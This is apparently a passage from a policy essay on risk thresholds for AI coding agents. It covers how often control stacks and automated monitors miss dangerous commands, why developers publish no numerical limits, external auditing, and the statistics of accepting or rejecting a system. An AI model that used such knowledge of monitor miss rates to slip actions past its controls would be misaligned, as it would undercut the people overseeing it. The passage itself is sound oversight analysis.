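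No AI developer appears to have published a numerical limit on the probability of harm from a coding agent, or on the joint miss rate of the controls around one. Developers do publish test results, response times and definitions of severe harm. Readers can judge whether a result looks good, but without a stated limit they can't tell whether a worse one would have led the developer to withhold the product.

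Jackson supports shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that OpenAI made the decision itself. A company loses money when it delays a model, its competitors may be less cautious, and outsiders have to take its word that a later version has improved. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements and independent assessment. He also endorses four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks and one on standards for AI auditors.

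Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before those standards are ready. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own process and reported its tests accurately, but would also need a defined risk limit to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

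### Thresholds that current evidence could support

Existing tests can support a narrow threshold that compares auto mode with manual approval. A company whose developers approve routine prompts the way the testers did has good reason to prefer auto mode for catching obviously dangerous commands. The evidence doesn't cover developers who carefully review a few important actions.

A safety case can also justify a modest absolute threshold for a named version and a defined set of actions. In the tester study, the confidence interval for auto mode's miss rate was 9% to 13%, which would meet a 15% limit for commands of that kind if the testers saw a wide enough range of them. The result would not justify the same limit for vague requests on shared systems, where measured miss rates were several times higher. A useful threshold must therefore state which actions it covers, which settings were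 in force and how much confidence the developer needs.

Published evidence does not support a joint miss rate below 1% for a realistic stack. Yang's five layers came close, but the upper end of the interval was 1.3%, and nobody adapted attacks to the stack. A team might justify a limit of 1 in 10,000 or lower for a narrow control with fixed rules, where code review can supplement testing, but not for a model that reviews open-ended requests.

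A limit on harmful actions per year would be the most useful threshold for a company, because the company could compare the expected losses with the benefits. But using this threshold requires an estimate of how often agents attempt dangerous actions in the company's own work, and figures from public datasets or other companies may be far off. The company could measure this by running agents on systems where mistakes do little damage and reviewing a random sample of sessions, including those that nobody flagged.

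Rejecting a system takes less evidence than approving one. Suppose the limit is a 1% miss rate and a team tests 100 independent dangerous actions. Five misses would justify rejecting the system, because a system that met the limit would miss five or more in only about one of every 300 such tests. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 3%, so the same test could never show that the system met the limit. Likewise, OpenAI could have had good grounds to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without being able to prove that any other model was safe enough to release.
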